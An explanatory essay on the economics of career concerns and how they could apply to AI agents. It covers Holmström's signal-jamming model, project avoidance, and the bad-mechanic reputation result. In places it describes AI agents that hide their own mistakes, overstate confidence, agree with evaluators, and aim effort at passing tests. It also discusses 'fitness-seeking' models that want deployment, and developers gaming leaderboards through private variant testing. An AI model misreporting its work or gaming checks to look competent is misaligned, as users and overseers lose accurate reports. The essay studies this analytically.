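# Career Concerns and AI Agents: How a Stake in Looking Competent Distorts Work, Advice and Reporting

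## What career concerns are and how an AI agent could have them

Career concerns are incentives that arise because a person's present performance changes what others believe about her ability, and those beliefs determine her future work or pay. For example, a young lawyer on a fixed salary earns nothing extra that month for rewriting a brief at midnight, but she may make partner in six years if the partners come to think she is good. Economists call this an implicit incentive because no contract states the reward. They have studied career concerns since about 1980, mostly in managers of companies and investment funds. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same ideas to AI agents, which are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks for a user with some independence.

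In the theory, a principal delegates a task, an agent does the work, and an evaluator estimates the agent's ability. The principal is often also the evaluator. The agent's perceived ability, or reputation for ability, is the evaluator's current estimate.

### Hidden effort, hidden ability and Fama's claim

A principal usually doesn't know how hard an agent worked or how good it is. Economists call the problem caused by hidden effort moral hazard, and the problem caused by hidden ability adverse selection. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models both for an AI agent that a client hires for a single job. The agent's type, θ, determines how productive it is. Its action, a, improves the result but uses resources such as computing time. The job yields a value, Z(θ, a), that also depends partly on chance. The client sees Z but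 not θ or a, so it can't tell whether a good result came from an able agent that made little effort, a weak one that worked hard, or luck.

The client can write a contract that pays for results, but then the agent's pay also depends on luck. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980), Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed that the labour market gives managers much of the same incentive without such a contract. He considered the large corporation, whose shareholders spread their money over many firms and have little reason to watch any one of them. This seems to leave a manager free to shirk, or to spend the firm's money on comforts, at their expense. But employers treat a manager's past successes and failures as information about talent and set later wages accordingly. The manager may lose nothing this year from a bad year but earn less afterwards, perhaps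 at another firm. Fama called this "ex post settling up".

Fama gave three conditions under which changes in a manager's future wages remove the incentive problem completely. First, the manager's talent and taste for comforts on the job must be uncertain and liable to change, so that employers have to keep inferring them from performance. Second, employers must use this information rationally. Third, the resulting wage changes must be large enough to offset the gain from shirking. Fama conceded that the third condition, stated this generally, nearly assumes the conclusion, and he supplied a model in which it holds.

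In that model, a manager's measured output each year is an expected value plus noise, and the expected value drifts at random from year to year. Each year's wage equals the output that employers expect, given the whole record. The best forecast gives last year's output a weight of 1 − φ, the output of the year before φ(1 − φ), the one before that φ²(1 − φ), and so on, where φ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurements are noisier. These weights add up to 1. If φ is 0.5 and a manager shirks so that output falls short by 100, the next wage is 50 lower than it would have been, the one after is 25 lower, then 12.5, and so on until the manager has paid back the whole 100. More noise slows the repayment but doesn't reduce the total, provided that interest rates are zero and the career is long enough.

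Fama acknowledged that a manager near retirement avoids part of this settling up. He thought the pressure could also be too strong. A young economist, for example, may gain or lose more in reputation from the quality of one article than the article is worth to its publisher. Fama did not claim that settling up is always complete, and he left its strength in any given case to empirical work. He also did not explicitly work out how hard a manager who knows all this would choose to work. The economist Bengt Holmström set out to test Fama's claim by working this out in a paper first published in 1982.

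### How an evaluator learns about ability

Both arguments rely on a probability calculation. Suppose an agent is either able or weak, and the evaluator who hired it initially considers the two equally likely. An able agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 90% of the time, and a weak one 60% of the time.

Picture 200 such agents, 100 of each sort, and give each of them one task. Ninety of the able ones succeed and so do 60 of the weak ones. Of the 150 successes, then, 90 belong to able agents, and an evaluator who sees a success should raise her probability of "able" from 0.5 to 90/150, or 0.6. The failures number 50, of which only 10 belong to able agents. A failure should lower her probability to 10/50, or 0.2. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads:

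P(able | result) = P(able) × P(result | able) ÷ P(result)

A failure moves the belief more than a success does, because able agents rarely fail but weak agents often succeed. Each success multiplies the odds that the agent is able by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 4. If an agent fails its first task and succeeds at the next three, the belief is still a little below its starting point of 0.5, and it takes a fourth success to raise it above that.

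On average, though, a test leaves the evaluator's belief at 0.5. There is a 0.75 probability of a success, which would raise her belief to 0.6, and a 0.25 probability of a failure, which would lower it to 0.2. The average is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. If she expected the test to raise or lower her opinion of the agent on average, she would already have changed it.

The agent has a stake because the principal then decides whether to keep it. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017) describes the usual rule for a chief executive, under which the board dismisses her if the firm would be worth more under someone else, after allowing for the cost of the change. In the example, an agent that has just succeeded will succeed at its next task with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.66 for one that has just failed and 0.75 for an untried replacement. A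 principal who looks only at the next task, and who can switch at no cost, keeps the agent after a success and replaces it after a failure. If switching costs her more than 0.09 of what a success is worth to her, she keeps the agent either way, and the career concern over this one task disappears.

Real evaluators may react more sharply to new evidence than perfectly rational ones would. Hermalin and Weisbach cite psychologists' findings that people tend to give new signals too much weight and their prior information too little. They conclude that models that assume perfectly rational evaluators could understate the effects they describe.

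### A reputation for ability and a reputation for honesty

A good reputation usually means a reputation for both competence and good character. Career-concerns models deal with competence. Hermalin and Weisbach distinguish the two at the start of their review, writing that investors need to know that managers will not pursue their own ends, but that even well-intentioned managers will lose investors' money if they are incompetent.

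Some agents depend mainly on a reputation for honesty rather than competence. Fama mentions outside auditors, whose price in the market depends largely on how well they resist distorting the accounts in favour of one party to the firm. Much writing on markets for AI agents also concerns honesty. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), for example, leaves out the wish to look competent and treats reputation as a kind of capital that attracts future business. It asks when the party behind an agent would rather take one large dishonest gain, let the reputation collapse and come back under a new identity.

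A report that improves an agent's reputation for honesty can also damage its reputation for ability. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who is unsure about both traits. Before each task, the agent privately learns whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. An honest agent reports what it has learned, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over time. Suppose all strategic agents report high confidence every time. Only an honest agent would then report low confidence, so such a report sharply raises the user's belief in the agent's honesty. It also lowers her belief in the agent's ability, because it suggests a hard task, and weak agents draw hard tasks more often than able ones do.

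The same split appears whenever an agent notices its own mistake and nobody else has. Admitting it would help the agent's reputation for honesty but hurt its reputation for ability, so an agent that cares only about looking competent has a reason to keep quiet.

### What future use means for an AI agent

An AI agent earns no wage, so the nearest thing it has to a career is future use, meaning whether someone chooses it or calls it again, or keeps it in service. Zhang and colleagues define an AI agent's reputation as economists do, as the updated belief about the agent's type given its history. That history may include earlier output, client reviews, benchmark scores and certificates. They point out that benchmarks and word of mouth already sort language models into leaders and laggards, with large effects on which ones people use.

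In the simplest case, a user tries a coding agent on Monday and decides on Tuesday whether to use it again. Software can make this choice at a larger scale. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT included a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a query. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct. A model's record with past users therefore affected which queries it received later. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan and gave them a fast, cheap model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

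Marketplaces would bring the arrangement closer to a human labour market. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that reputation scores could determine which agents are eligible for a task, so that an agent with a damaged reputation would earn less later. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), clients cannot observe an agent's ability at a task, and a reputation mechanism rates each agent on the outcomes of its previous jobs. At least one company has started to build such a marketplace. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a blockchain network on which software agents pay one another automatically and build lasting reputations without human involvement.

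Finally, developers decide whether a model stays in service. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users objected. In January 2026 it announced a second retirement. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, retired Claude Opus 3 that month but kept it available to paying users, partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, keeping every old model available would be ideal, but the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models.

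GPT-4o's defenders liked its warmth and conversational style, and Opus 3's admirers liked its character; neither group mainly valued ability. Future use depends on price, speed, habit and charm as well as perceived ability, but only its dependence on perceived ability creates a career concern in the economists' sense. It is also less clear than with humans whether the career belongs to a single running copy of a model, the model version, the product or the company. How well the assumptions of the economic models apply to AI agents is a separate question from whether anything could give an agent a motive to look competent.

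### Three routes for a career motive

Training could give an AI agent a career concern. Developers commonly adjust a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever patterns in the model led to highly rated outputs. The ratings may come from automatic tests, from people, or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. This training selects for favourable evaluations, and several different motives would do well under it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a family of motivations aimed at having influence through deployment, or at something just before deployment in the chain of causes, such as reward during training. A model with such a motivation would care how evaluators judged it because their judgement decided whether it went on to be used, which is close to a career concern. Training could also instil the corresponding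 habits, such as sounding sure, without the model considering its future at all.

A developer can write career stakes directly into an agent's prompt. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, published text he had found in the application files of Windsurf, a code editor made by the company Codeium. In the text, the model is an expert coder who badly needs money for their mother's cancer treatment and must pretend to be an AI, and whose predecessor "was killed for not validating their work themselves". The text's presence in the files does not establish that Codeium used it with customers. A memory that carries ratings or complaints from one task to the next could create similar stakes without anyone writing a threat.

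The last way an AI agent could come to have career concerns is through its developer's business. Many companies charge for AI by the token, a small unit of text. Zhang and colleagues observe that this rewards needlessly long answers, and that a model trained only to maximise its developer's profits could come to produce them. In the game that Arghal and colleagues study, the agent collects a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the task succeeds, so only the prospect of losing later fees restrains it. They stress that nobody has to design such an objective deliberately, because tuning on human feedback can push a model in the same direction. In these cases the career at stake may be entirely the company's, and the model needs no notion of its own future as long as its developer has tuned it, or built the product around it, to keep customers coming back.

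The models predict that an agent with such a stake, however the stake arose, will put in more effort than its contract rewards. They also predict that it will copy its peers, agree with its evaluator, overstate its confidence, hide its failures and avoid decisions that would reveal its ability.

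## Working harder to look more able

Holmström tested Fama's claim with a model that first appeared in a collection and then in a journal in 1999. Fama's conclusion holds in one special case of the model. In other cases, career concerns can make an agent work too hard early on and too little later.

### Output, belief and wage

In each period the agent produces an output

y = θ + a + ε

where θ is its ability, a is its effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. Evaluators see y but none of its three parts. Nobody knows θ at the start, including the agent, so the agent has no private knowledge of its talent to hide. Everyone begins with the same belief about θ, a bell curve with mean m and precision h. Precision is one divided by the variance, so new evidence moves a precise belief very little. Luck also follows a bell curve, with precision hε. Effort costs the agent something, and each extra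 unit costs more than the last.

Employers compete for the agent and pay it in advance, and no contract ties its pay to results. Its wage therefore equals the output they expect, which is their current estimate of its ability plus the effort, a*, they expect from it.

When the output arrives, the evaluators subtract the effort they expected and treat the remainder, z = y − a*, as evidence of ability. Their new estimate is an average of the old estimate and z, weighted by precision:

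new m = (h × old m + hε × z) ÷ (h + hε)

The precision of their belief then rises from h to h + hε.

Suppose the estimate is 10, both precisions equal 1, and evaluators expect an effort of 2, so they expect an output of 12. If the agent's ability is 10 and it supplies an effort of 2 with average luck, output is 12, z is 10 and the estimate stays at 10. If the agent instead supplies an effort of only 1, output is 11. The evaluators can't see the lower effort, so they still subtract 2, take the remaining 9 as a sign of lower ability and cut their estimate to 9.5.

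An effort of 3 would raise the estimate to 10.5, but only if the evaluators still expected 2. They know how burdensome the agent finds effort and how much it values the future, so they can work out its best choice. If that were 3, they would expect 3 and subtract 3. In equilibrium, the agent supplies exactly the effort that evaluators expect, and their estimate of its ability is right on average. The effort earns the agent no extra reputation, but it can't stop, because evaluators would mistake any shortfall for a lack of ability. Economists use the term signal jamming for this situation, in which the agent takes an unobserved action that shifts the evidence about its ability, even though the evaluators expect the action and correct for it. Hermalin and Weisbach compare the agent to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

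### Why the incentive fades

To find the equilibrium effort, follow one extra unit of it through the agent's later wages. If ability is fixed, evaluators eventually give every past output the same weight. With both precisions equal to 1 at the start, an extra unit of output in the first period raises the second wage by 1/2, the third by 1/3, the fourth by 1/4 and so on. The agent values each period at β times the one before, where β, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It therefore works until one more unit of effort would cost it

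β/2 + β²/3 + β³/4 + …

An efficient agent would stop where the last unit of effort costs exactly 1, because a unit of effort adds one unit of output.

Hermalin and Weisbach calculate this sum for a ten-period career with β = 0.9. It is about 1.35 in the first period, so the agent works harder than is efficient. It then falls to 1.00 in the second period, 0.49 in the fifth, 0.09 in the ninth and 0 in the tenth. If the disutility of effort a is a²/2, these numbers are also the amounts of effort. Gibbons (1996) summarises the pattern in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* by saying that managers typically work too hard in their early years and not hard enough in their later ones.

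Part of the decline comes from approaching retirement, since there are fewer wages left to influence. The rest comes from evaluators learning the agent's ability. In a career with no end, and β still at 0.9, the incentive still falls from 1.56 in the first period to 0.53 in the tenth and 0.08 in the hundredth. By then the evaluators know the agent's ability so well that one more result barely changes their minds. Agents with equally long records work equally hard, however able they turn out to be, because the incentive depends on how much evaluators still have to learn and not on what they have learned so far.

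These figures use a corrected formula. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, pointed out that Holmström's printed sum starts one period too early and so includes the current wage, which the employer has already paid. In the endless career above, the printed version would give 2.56 for the first period instead of 1.56. Heinsalu also added an assumption that Holmström had left out, that the agent dislikes even the first bit of effort. Without it, effort would not fall to zero as the incentive vanishes, because an agent that doesn't mind working up to some level will keep working at that level with no career incentive.

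### When ability keeps changing

In a second version of Holmström's model, ability receives a random shock each period, as it does in Fama's, so employers never finish learning about it. Let r be the variance of these shocks divided by the variance of luck. A high r means that ability changes a lot relative to the luck in the results.

Let μ be the weight that evaluators leave on their old estimate when a new output arrives, so that the new evidence gets 1 − μ. Bayes' rule makes the next period's μ equal to 1/(2 + r − μ). Over time μ settles at the value that this formula returns unchanged, which solves μ² − (2 + r)μ + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

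μ* = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

This μ* plays the part of φ in Fama's model, so an extra unit of output raises later wages by 1 − μ*, (1 − μ*)μ*, (1 − μ*)μ*² and so on. Discounting each of these and adding them up gives the incentive to work:

marginal cost of effort = β(1 − μ*) ÷ (1 − βμ*)

If r = 1 and β = 0.9, then μ* is 0.38 and the incentive is 0.85, not far below the efficient value of 1. If ability is much steadier, with r = 0.01, then μ* rises to 0.90 and the incentive falls to 0.46. The agent collects the same total either way, but when r is low, most of it arrives late and is heavily discounted. A more patient agent loses less from the delay, so with β = 0.99 and r = 0.01, the incentive is 0.90.

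When β equals 1, the formula gives exactly 1 for any r above zero. This is the special case in which Fama was right, and it requires an agent that doesn't discount the future, doesn't mind risk and has an ability that never stops changing. Heinsalu noted that even this agent has no well-defined best choice, because an endless undiscounted career has infinite value. One can still define its choice as the effort at which marginal cost equals 1. Heinsalu also found that Holmström's general formula for this version of the model contains one factor of μ too many. With r = 1 and β = 0.9, that formula would lead to 0.32 rather than 0.85. Holmström's printed long-run formula was correct, although it did not follow from the general one, and Heinsalu concluded that the article's results stand qualitatively.

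When evaluators know little about a new agent, it starts above its long-run level of effort and gradually eases off. If they begin with an unusually precise belief about its ability, it starts below that level and works up to it.

### Too much effort, or effort on the wrong thing

In the examples so far, one more unit of perceived ability always earns the agent one more unit of pay. Labour markets often reward extra ability more at the top, because employers give the jobs where ability matters most to the people they think are most able. Suppose an extra unit of ability is worth 1 in a small job and 3 in a large one, and an agent has an even chance of landing in either. For simplicity, suppose also that luck doesn't affect results and that future pay isn't discounted. An extra unit of effort today still produces one unit of output, but on average it adds 2 to the agent's later pay. The agent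 therefore works until the last unit of effort costs it 2, which is twice the value of the output that unit produces. An extreme case is a student who studies a subject that will never be useful, only because employers treat the grades as a sign of ability.

Effort can also go to the wrong task, a problem familiar to employers who pay bonuses on a narrow measure. Gibbons describes how Sears, the American retailer, abolished commissions in its car-repair shops in 1992 after mechanics had misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Dropping the bonus may not solve the problem. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the example of a school that tests its pupils but doesn't pay teachers by the scores. Teachers may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and can later lead to a higher salary or a better class.

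Kaarbøe and Olsen model this with two lists of numbers. One shows how much effort on each task adds to what the principal values, and the other shows how much it adds to what she can measure. For example, a coding agent may have to make its code both pass tests and be easy to maintain. A unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal, but evaluators see only the test results. If effort of a on a task costs a²/2 and the career incentive is 0.85, the agent puts 0.85 into passing tests and nothing into maintenance. The value it creates, minus the cost of its effort, is about 0.49, compared with 1 if it put efficient effort into both tasks.

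Kaarbøe and Olsen find that an organisation can gain by ignoring information about talent. If it promotes whoever seems most able on all the available evidence, staff may spend their effort on work that reveals talent but has little value. A rigid rule that promotes on one verifiable measure removes that incentive, but it sometimes promotes the weaker candidate. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm those wrong promotions do.

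Having many tasks weakens the incentive, even when evaluators can see every task. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, modelled the career concerns of officials in government agencies. They found that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders aren't sure which missions an agency is really pursuing, and that specialisation strengthens them. The updating rule above suggests why extra tasks have this effect. Suppose that the same ability matters for every task and that each task gives a separate result, with all precisions equal to 1. An extra unit of output on one task then raises the estimate of ability by 1/2 if it is the only task, by 1/3 if there are two tasks, and by 1/6 if there are five, because the evaluator relies less on each result when there are more of them.

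### Combining a career with explicit pay

If career incentives fade, an employer can make up for the loss by tying pay to results. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, argued that the best contract optimizes the total incentive from career concerns and performance pay. Under such a contract, performance pay is low for a young manager, who has a long career to protect, and highest for one close to retirement.

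The two kinds of incentive also interact. Suppose next year's contract will give the manager a share b of her output. Her fixed pay then has to cover only the remaining 1 − b of what employers expect her to produce, so a better reputation raises it by only 1 − b times as much as it would without the share. If b were 1, she would keep everything she produced, and her employer would no longer care how able she was. Hermalin and Weisbach explain that employers seldom offer such contracts because the manager would have to bear all the risk of bad luck, and someone would have to make her pay her employer in years when her contribution was negative.

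Gibbons and Murphy tested their prediction on the pay of chief executives at large American corporations. They found that salary and bonus responded significantly more strongly to the company's stock-market performance when a chief executive was near the end of her career than in the middle of it. Gibbons reports that Gompers and Lerner found a similar pattern among venture capitalists. The economist Sherwin Rosen also judged that the available evidence supported the idea that pay depends more on current performance later in a career. He put the elasticity of top executives' pay with respect to stock-market returns at only about 0.1, so a 10% higher return goes with about 1% more pay. In his view, the threat of losing their reputation probably provides some of the incentive that direct pay would otherwise have to provide.

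The pattern Gibbons and Murphy found has other possible explanations. Hermalin and Weisbach note that successful chief executives gain power over their boards and can use it to extract more pay. Boards also dismiss most failing chief executives in their first few years, and may have to promise survivors a later reward to get anyone to accept the risk. In an earlier study, from 1986, Murphy found that the link between pay and performance was strongest early in a chief executive's tenure, which seems to point the other way. Murphy took this as a sign that boards were still learning about ability. Both findings can hold if the link is strong at first, while the board is learning, weakens in mid-career and strengthens again when explicit pay has to replace the fading career incentive.

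None of these studies observed effort, and Hermalin and Weisbach consider a direct test of the model impossible for that reason. Researchers can measure the size of the reward, however. Boschen and Smith, whose work Hermalin and Weisbach review, found that a good year raises a chief executive's pay for the next four or five years, and that the total increase over those years is about ten times the increase in the year itself. In investment funds, a manager who does well attracts more money and so earns higher fees later. For a typical private equity fund, researchers estimated this indirect reward at 63% of the direct one, which comes from profit shares and the managers' own stake. The indirect reward was about three times the direct one for a typical hedge fund, 5.5 times for a new hedge fund and 3.3 times for a three-year-old one. This decline fits the prediction that early results count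 most. These findings are good evidence that career rewards are large and shrink with experience, but they don't show that the rewards make anyone work harder.

### What the model implies for AI agents

The evidence comes from managers, so any application to AI agents is inference. A model's weights (the numbers set by training) usually stay fixed after release. Its ability at a given kind of task is therefore about as close to Holmström's fixed θ as anything in a real labour market. It may also complete more jobs in a week than a manager does in a lifetime. If evaluators pool the results and the precisions are the same as in the earlier example, one more unit of output on the ten-thousandth job moves their estimate by about 1/10,000. An agent that cared only about its reputation, and decided separately on each job how hard to try, would soon have almost no reason to try hard.

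A new version makes users uncertain about the agent's ability again, which restores the incentive to look able. How much of the incentive returns depends on how much users judge the new version by the old one. If we treat the product, rather than each version, as having the career, its ability changes with every release. This resembles the case of changing ability, in which the incentive never disappears. The incentive can also last longer when evaluators don't share what they know. A user who ignores public ratings and has tried a coding agent only three times still knows little about its ability, even if millions of others have used it.

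However, much of an AI agent's effort is set for every copy at once, because training largely determines how long a model reasons and how often it checks its answers. If a developer raises effort by one unit on every job and evaluators don't expect it, every output rises by one unit, and after enough jobs the estimate of the model's ability rises by almost as much. Once a model has a long record, one more result barely changes that estimate, so a single running copy is free from career pressure, but the developer still has a strong incentive to tune the whole model to look able.

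It is also less obvious what an AI agent gives up by working harder. A manager gets tired and loses evenings, while an agent uses more computing time, which the developer or the customer pays for. Heinsalu's added assumption matters here because, if extra checking involves nothing that the agent was trained to avoid, it may go on checking its work after every reputational reason to do so has gone.

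Developers can also raise a model's measured ability without any extra effort on users' tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that a few large developers had privately tested many variants of a model and could choose which scores became public. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models. This is signal jamming by the firm, and it didn't require the variants to want to look able or to know that a ranking existed.

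If 27 variants are equally good and each score contains some random error, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the truth. With ten variants, it will be about one and a half above. Real variants differ in quality, so part of a winning score is genuine, and it is useful for a developer to find its best model this way. But an evaluator can subtract the part due to luck only if she knows how many variants the developer tried, and she doesn't know this when testing is private. In Holmström's model, evaluators can always work out how much to subtract.

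The leaderboard's operators replied that they invite all developers to submit more models, and that the process isn't unfair just because one developer chooses to run more tests than another. But equal access wouldn't remove the inflation. If evaluators assumed that every developer had tested 27 variants, they would mark down every score, and a developer that had tested only one would look worse than it was.

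## Avoiding decisions that would reveal ability

An agent that can choose some of its tasks can protect its reputation by avoiding those that would test its ability. Holmström took up this problem in the second half of the same paper. Firms often complained that their managers, especially the younger ones, were too cautious, and he thought economists had no good explanation for it. The caution was puzzling because a large firm can pay a manager a fixed wage, so that her pay doesn't depend on any project, and ask her to choose whatever is best for the firm. Holmström argued that much of a manager's talent lies in picking good investments, so every investment tests that talent. A fixed wage can't protect her from the result, because rival firms will bid for managers who seem able.

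### A test that gains nothing on average

In Holmström's first example, a manager looks through possible projects that nobody else can see and proposes at most one. She can prove the details of any project she proposes. But if she proposes nothing, nobody can check whether she had a good project.

Suppose a manager is as likely to be talented as not, and neither she nor the firm knows which. One project succeeds 90% of the time under a talented manager and 10% of the time under an untalented one. Success would raise her perceived ability from 0.5 to 0.9, and failure would lower it to 0.1. Each happens half the time, so her perceived ability would still average 0.5. If her future pay is proportional to her perceived ability, and she cares only about her average pay, she doesn't mind whether she takes on the project. Holmström therefore expected such a manager to propose the project the firm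 would like best.

A risk-averse manager, who would accept lower average pay if it were guaranteed, prefers to propose nothing. If her satisfaction is the square root of her pay, she would rather have a guaranteed reputation of 0.41 than take this test.

A second project has the same payoffs but succeeds 55% of the time under a talented manager and 45% under an untalented one. Both projects succeed half the time overall, so the firm has no reason to prefer either. The risk-averse manager much prefers the second, because people can put its failure down to circumstances and its result can only move her reputation to 0.55 or 0.45. She would still prefer the second project even if the first earned the firm twice as much, since her reputation doesn't depend on the firm's profit.

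A manager who wants to avoid revealing her ability may even choose the riskiest project available, as Hermalin and Weisbach point out, provided the evaluator knows how risky each project is. Luck has more effect on the result of a risky project, so that result may reveal less about her ability than a steady project's would. In Holmström's model of effort, if the variances of ability and luck are both 1, a result typically moves the estimate of ability by about 0.71. If the variance of luck is 9, the typical movement is only about 0.32.

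### When nobody can check the evidence for a project

Holmström's second example doesn't involve risk aversion. The firm has one project, which will either gain 1 or lose 1. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented manager's chance of success, s, varies by project and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The manager sees s but can't prove it to anyone, and she still doesn't know whether she is talented.

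The firm gains on average from any project with s above 0.5. With even odds of talent, for example, a project with s = 0.6 succeeds 55% of the time and earns the firm an average of 0.10.

Suppose the evaluator expects the manager to invest whenever s is above 0.5. The projects she takes on then have an average s of 0.75. By Bayes' rule, a success raises her perceived ability to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33. Not investing leaves it at 0.5, because talented and untalented managers come across weak projects equally often.

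A manager who sees s = 0.6 can expect a reputation of 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.33, or 0.48, if she invests, so she does better by doing nothing. She breaks even only at s = 0.75, so she turns down every project with s between 0.5 and 0.75, although the firm would profit from all of them. The evaluator can't see s and assumes each project is average among those she accepts, so he blames her too much when a weaker one fails.

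An evaluator who understands this will expect her to invest only when s is above 0.75. The average s among accepted projects is then 0.875, so a success raises her reputation to 0.64 and a failure lowers it to 0.20. But now she breaks even only at 0.875. Each time the evaluator corrects for her caution, her threshold moves halfway from its current value to 1, reaching 0.94, then 0.97. Holmström showed that the evaluator's expectations match her behaviour only when the threshold is 1, which means she never invests. He compared this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers can't judge quality and will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw them until there may be no trade left. The evaluator's correction kept the estimate of ability accurate when the agent was choosing only its effort, but here it stops the manager from investing at all.

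This extreme result depends on the example's assumptions. Holmström noted that a manager who knows she is underrated would want to take risks to prove it, so taking a risk would itself be a sign of talent. Risk-taking would also look good if talented managers found better projects on average, because doing nothing would then look bad. He also suggested that the problem could help explain why firms have such detailed and centralised procedures for approving investments. A record of what the manager knew at the time lets the firm judge her more fairly afterwards.

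Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, model managers who learn how good they are and firms that can tie pay to a project's result. A manager with a poor reputation invests too much, one with a middling reputation invests too little, and one with a high reputation invests efficiently. Performance pay only partly corrects this. To get a manager to take a sensible risk with her career, a firm may have to pay her generously when the project fails. Caruana and Celentani suggest this as a possible reason for golden parachutes.

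### Bold newcomers and stubborn veterans

A manager's decisions can reveal her ability before anyone knows how they turned out. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) studied a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. She knows how good her information is, but her evaluators see only how much she invests. At first she exaggerates what she has learned, and later she becomes unwilling to change her investments in response to new information.

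A small calculation shows why the same motive has opposite effects at different times. Suppose two managers receive new information every year about the best size for a project, which is fixed but unknown, and their initial uncertainty about it has a variance of 1. The slow learner's information each year is as precise as what both knew at the start, and the fast learner's is three times as precise. If both follow their information honestly, the fast learner changes her estimate more in the first year, typically by 0.87 compared with 0.71. She changes it less in the second year, typically by 0.33 compared with 0.41, because she was already closer to the truth.

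A large first move and a small second one are therefore both signs of a fast learner. A slow learner who wants to look like one will overreact to her first piece of information and then stick to her decision when she ought to revise it. Fast learners also have to exaggerate if they want to stand out. Prendergast and Stole emphasise that the result comes purely from evaluators learning about competence, and doesn't depend on the manager disliking risk or on the rewards being especially large at the top.

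### The mechanic who avoids necessary repairs

In the examples so far, the agent fears a bad result. A good agent may also avoid a correct decision because bad agents make the same one. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that this can destroy all the value of an honest expert's services. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) sets out the example of a car mechanic.

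Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and a good mechanic, the wrong one is worth −2 to each, and staying at home is worth 0. If good mechanics are honest, customers will come as long as the probability that the mechanic is bad is below two-thirds.

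A good mechanic replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If that probability starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.64 after four new engines in a row. After a fifth it would be 0.78, and nobody would come again. When a good mechanic has replaced four in a row and the fifth car does need a new engine, she can do a tune-up instead. She loses 2 today but proves that she is good, because a bad mechanic never does a tune-up. If she cares enough about later customers, she will do the tune-up.

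The fifth customer can work out that a good mechanic will give him a tune-up and a bad one will give him a new engine, whatever is wrong with his car. Either repair is right only half the time, so he expects to lose 0.5 and stays at home. A fourth engine replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, so she will avoid that one too, and the fourth customer will also stay away. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Only one honest mechanic in 32 would have started with five bad engines in a row, yet fear of that run is enough to keep every customer away. Once customers stop coming, the mechanic can't win them back, because without cars to repair she can't show that she is honest.

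According to Ely and colleagues, the result holds only if customers are free to stay away and anything a mechanic could do to attract them might also look like a sign of a bad mechanic. It fails if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic would be honest whatever the consequences. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can also be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-term aims. Shortening customers' memories helps less. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a long record of recent repairs still ruins the market, while a short one avoids the problem only because customers never learn enough from it to change their decisions.

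*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that motorists in California's market for vehicle emissions inspections were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Researchers who took a test car to garages undercover found both unnecessary repairs and missed ones, and they did not get significantly better service when they posed as regular customers. The model predicts missed repairs, but careless or incompetent mechanics would miss them too.

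The mechanic is mainly protecting a reputation for honesty, but an agent can protect a reputation for ability in the same way. Suppose weak coding agents often rewrite a whole program because they can't find the bug. An able agent that can see a program needs rewriting then has a reason to patch it instead, to avoid looking weak.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found a similar problem in advice. A financial adviser may share her client's interests, but the client may suspect that she is trying to unload a particular stock. If she honestly recommends the stock, his suspicion grows, even if the stock then does well. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will advise against the stock whatever she knows, and the client, who understands this, learns nothing from her. This can happen even if she wants a good reputation only so that he will listen to her honest advice in future.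 Morris also found benefits that could outweigh the loss, since the same concern makes a biased adviser tone down her advice and can help the client find out whether his adviser is biased.

### Easy cases and spotless records

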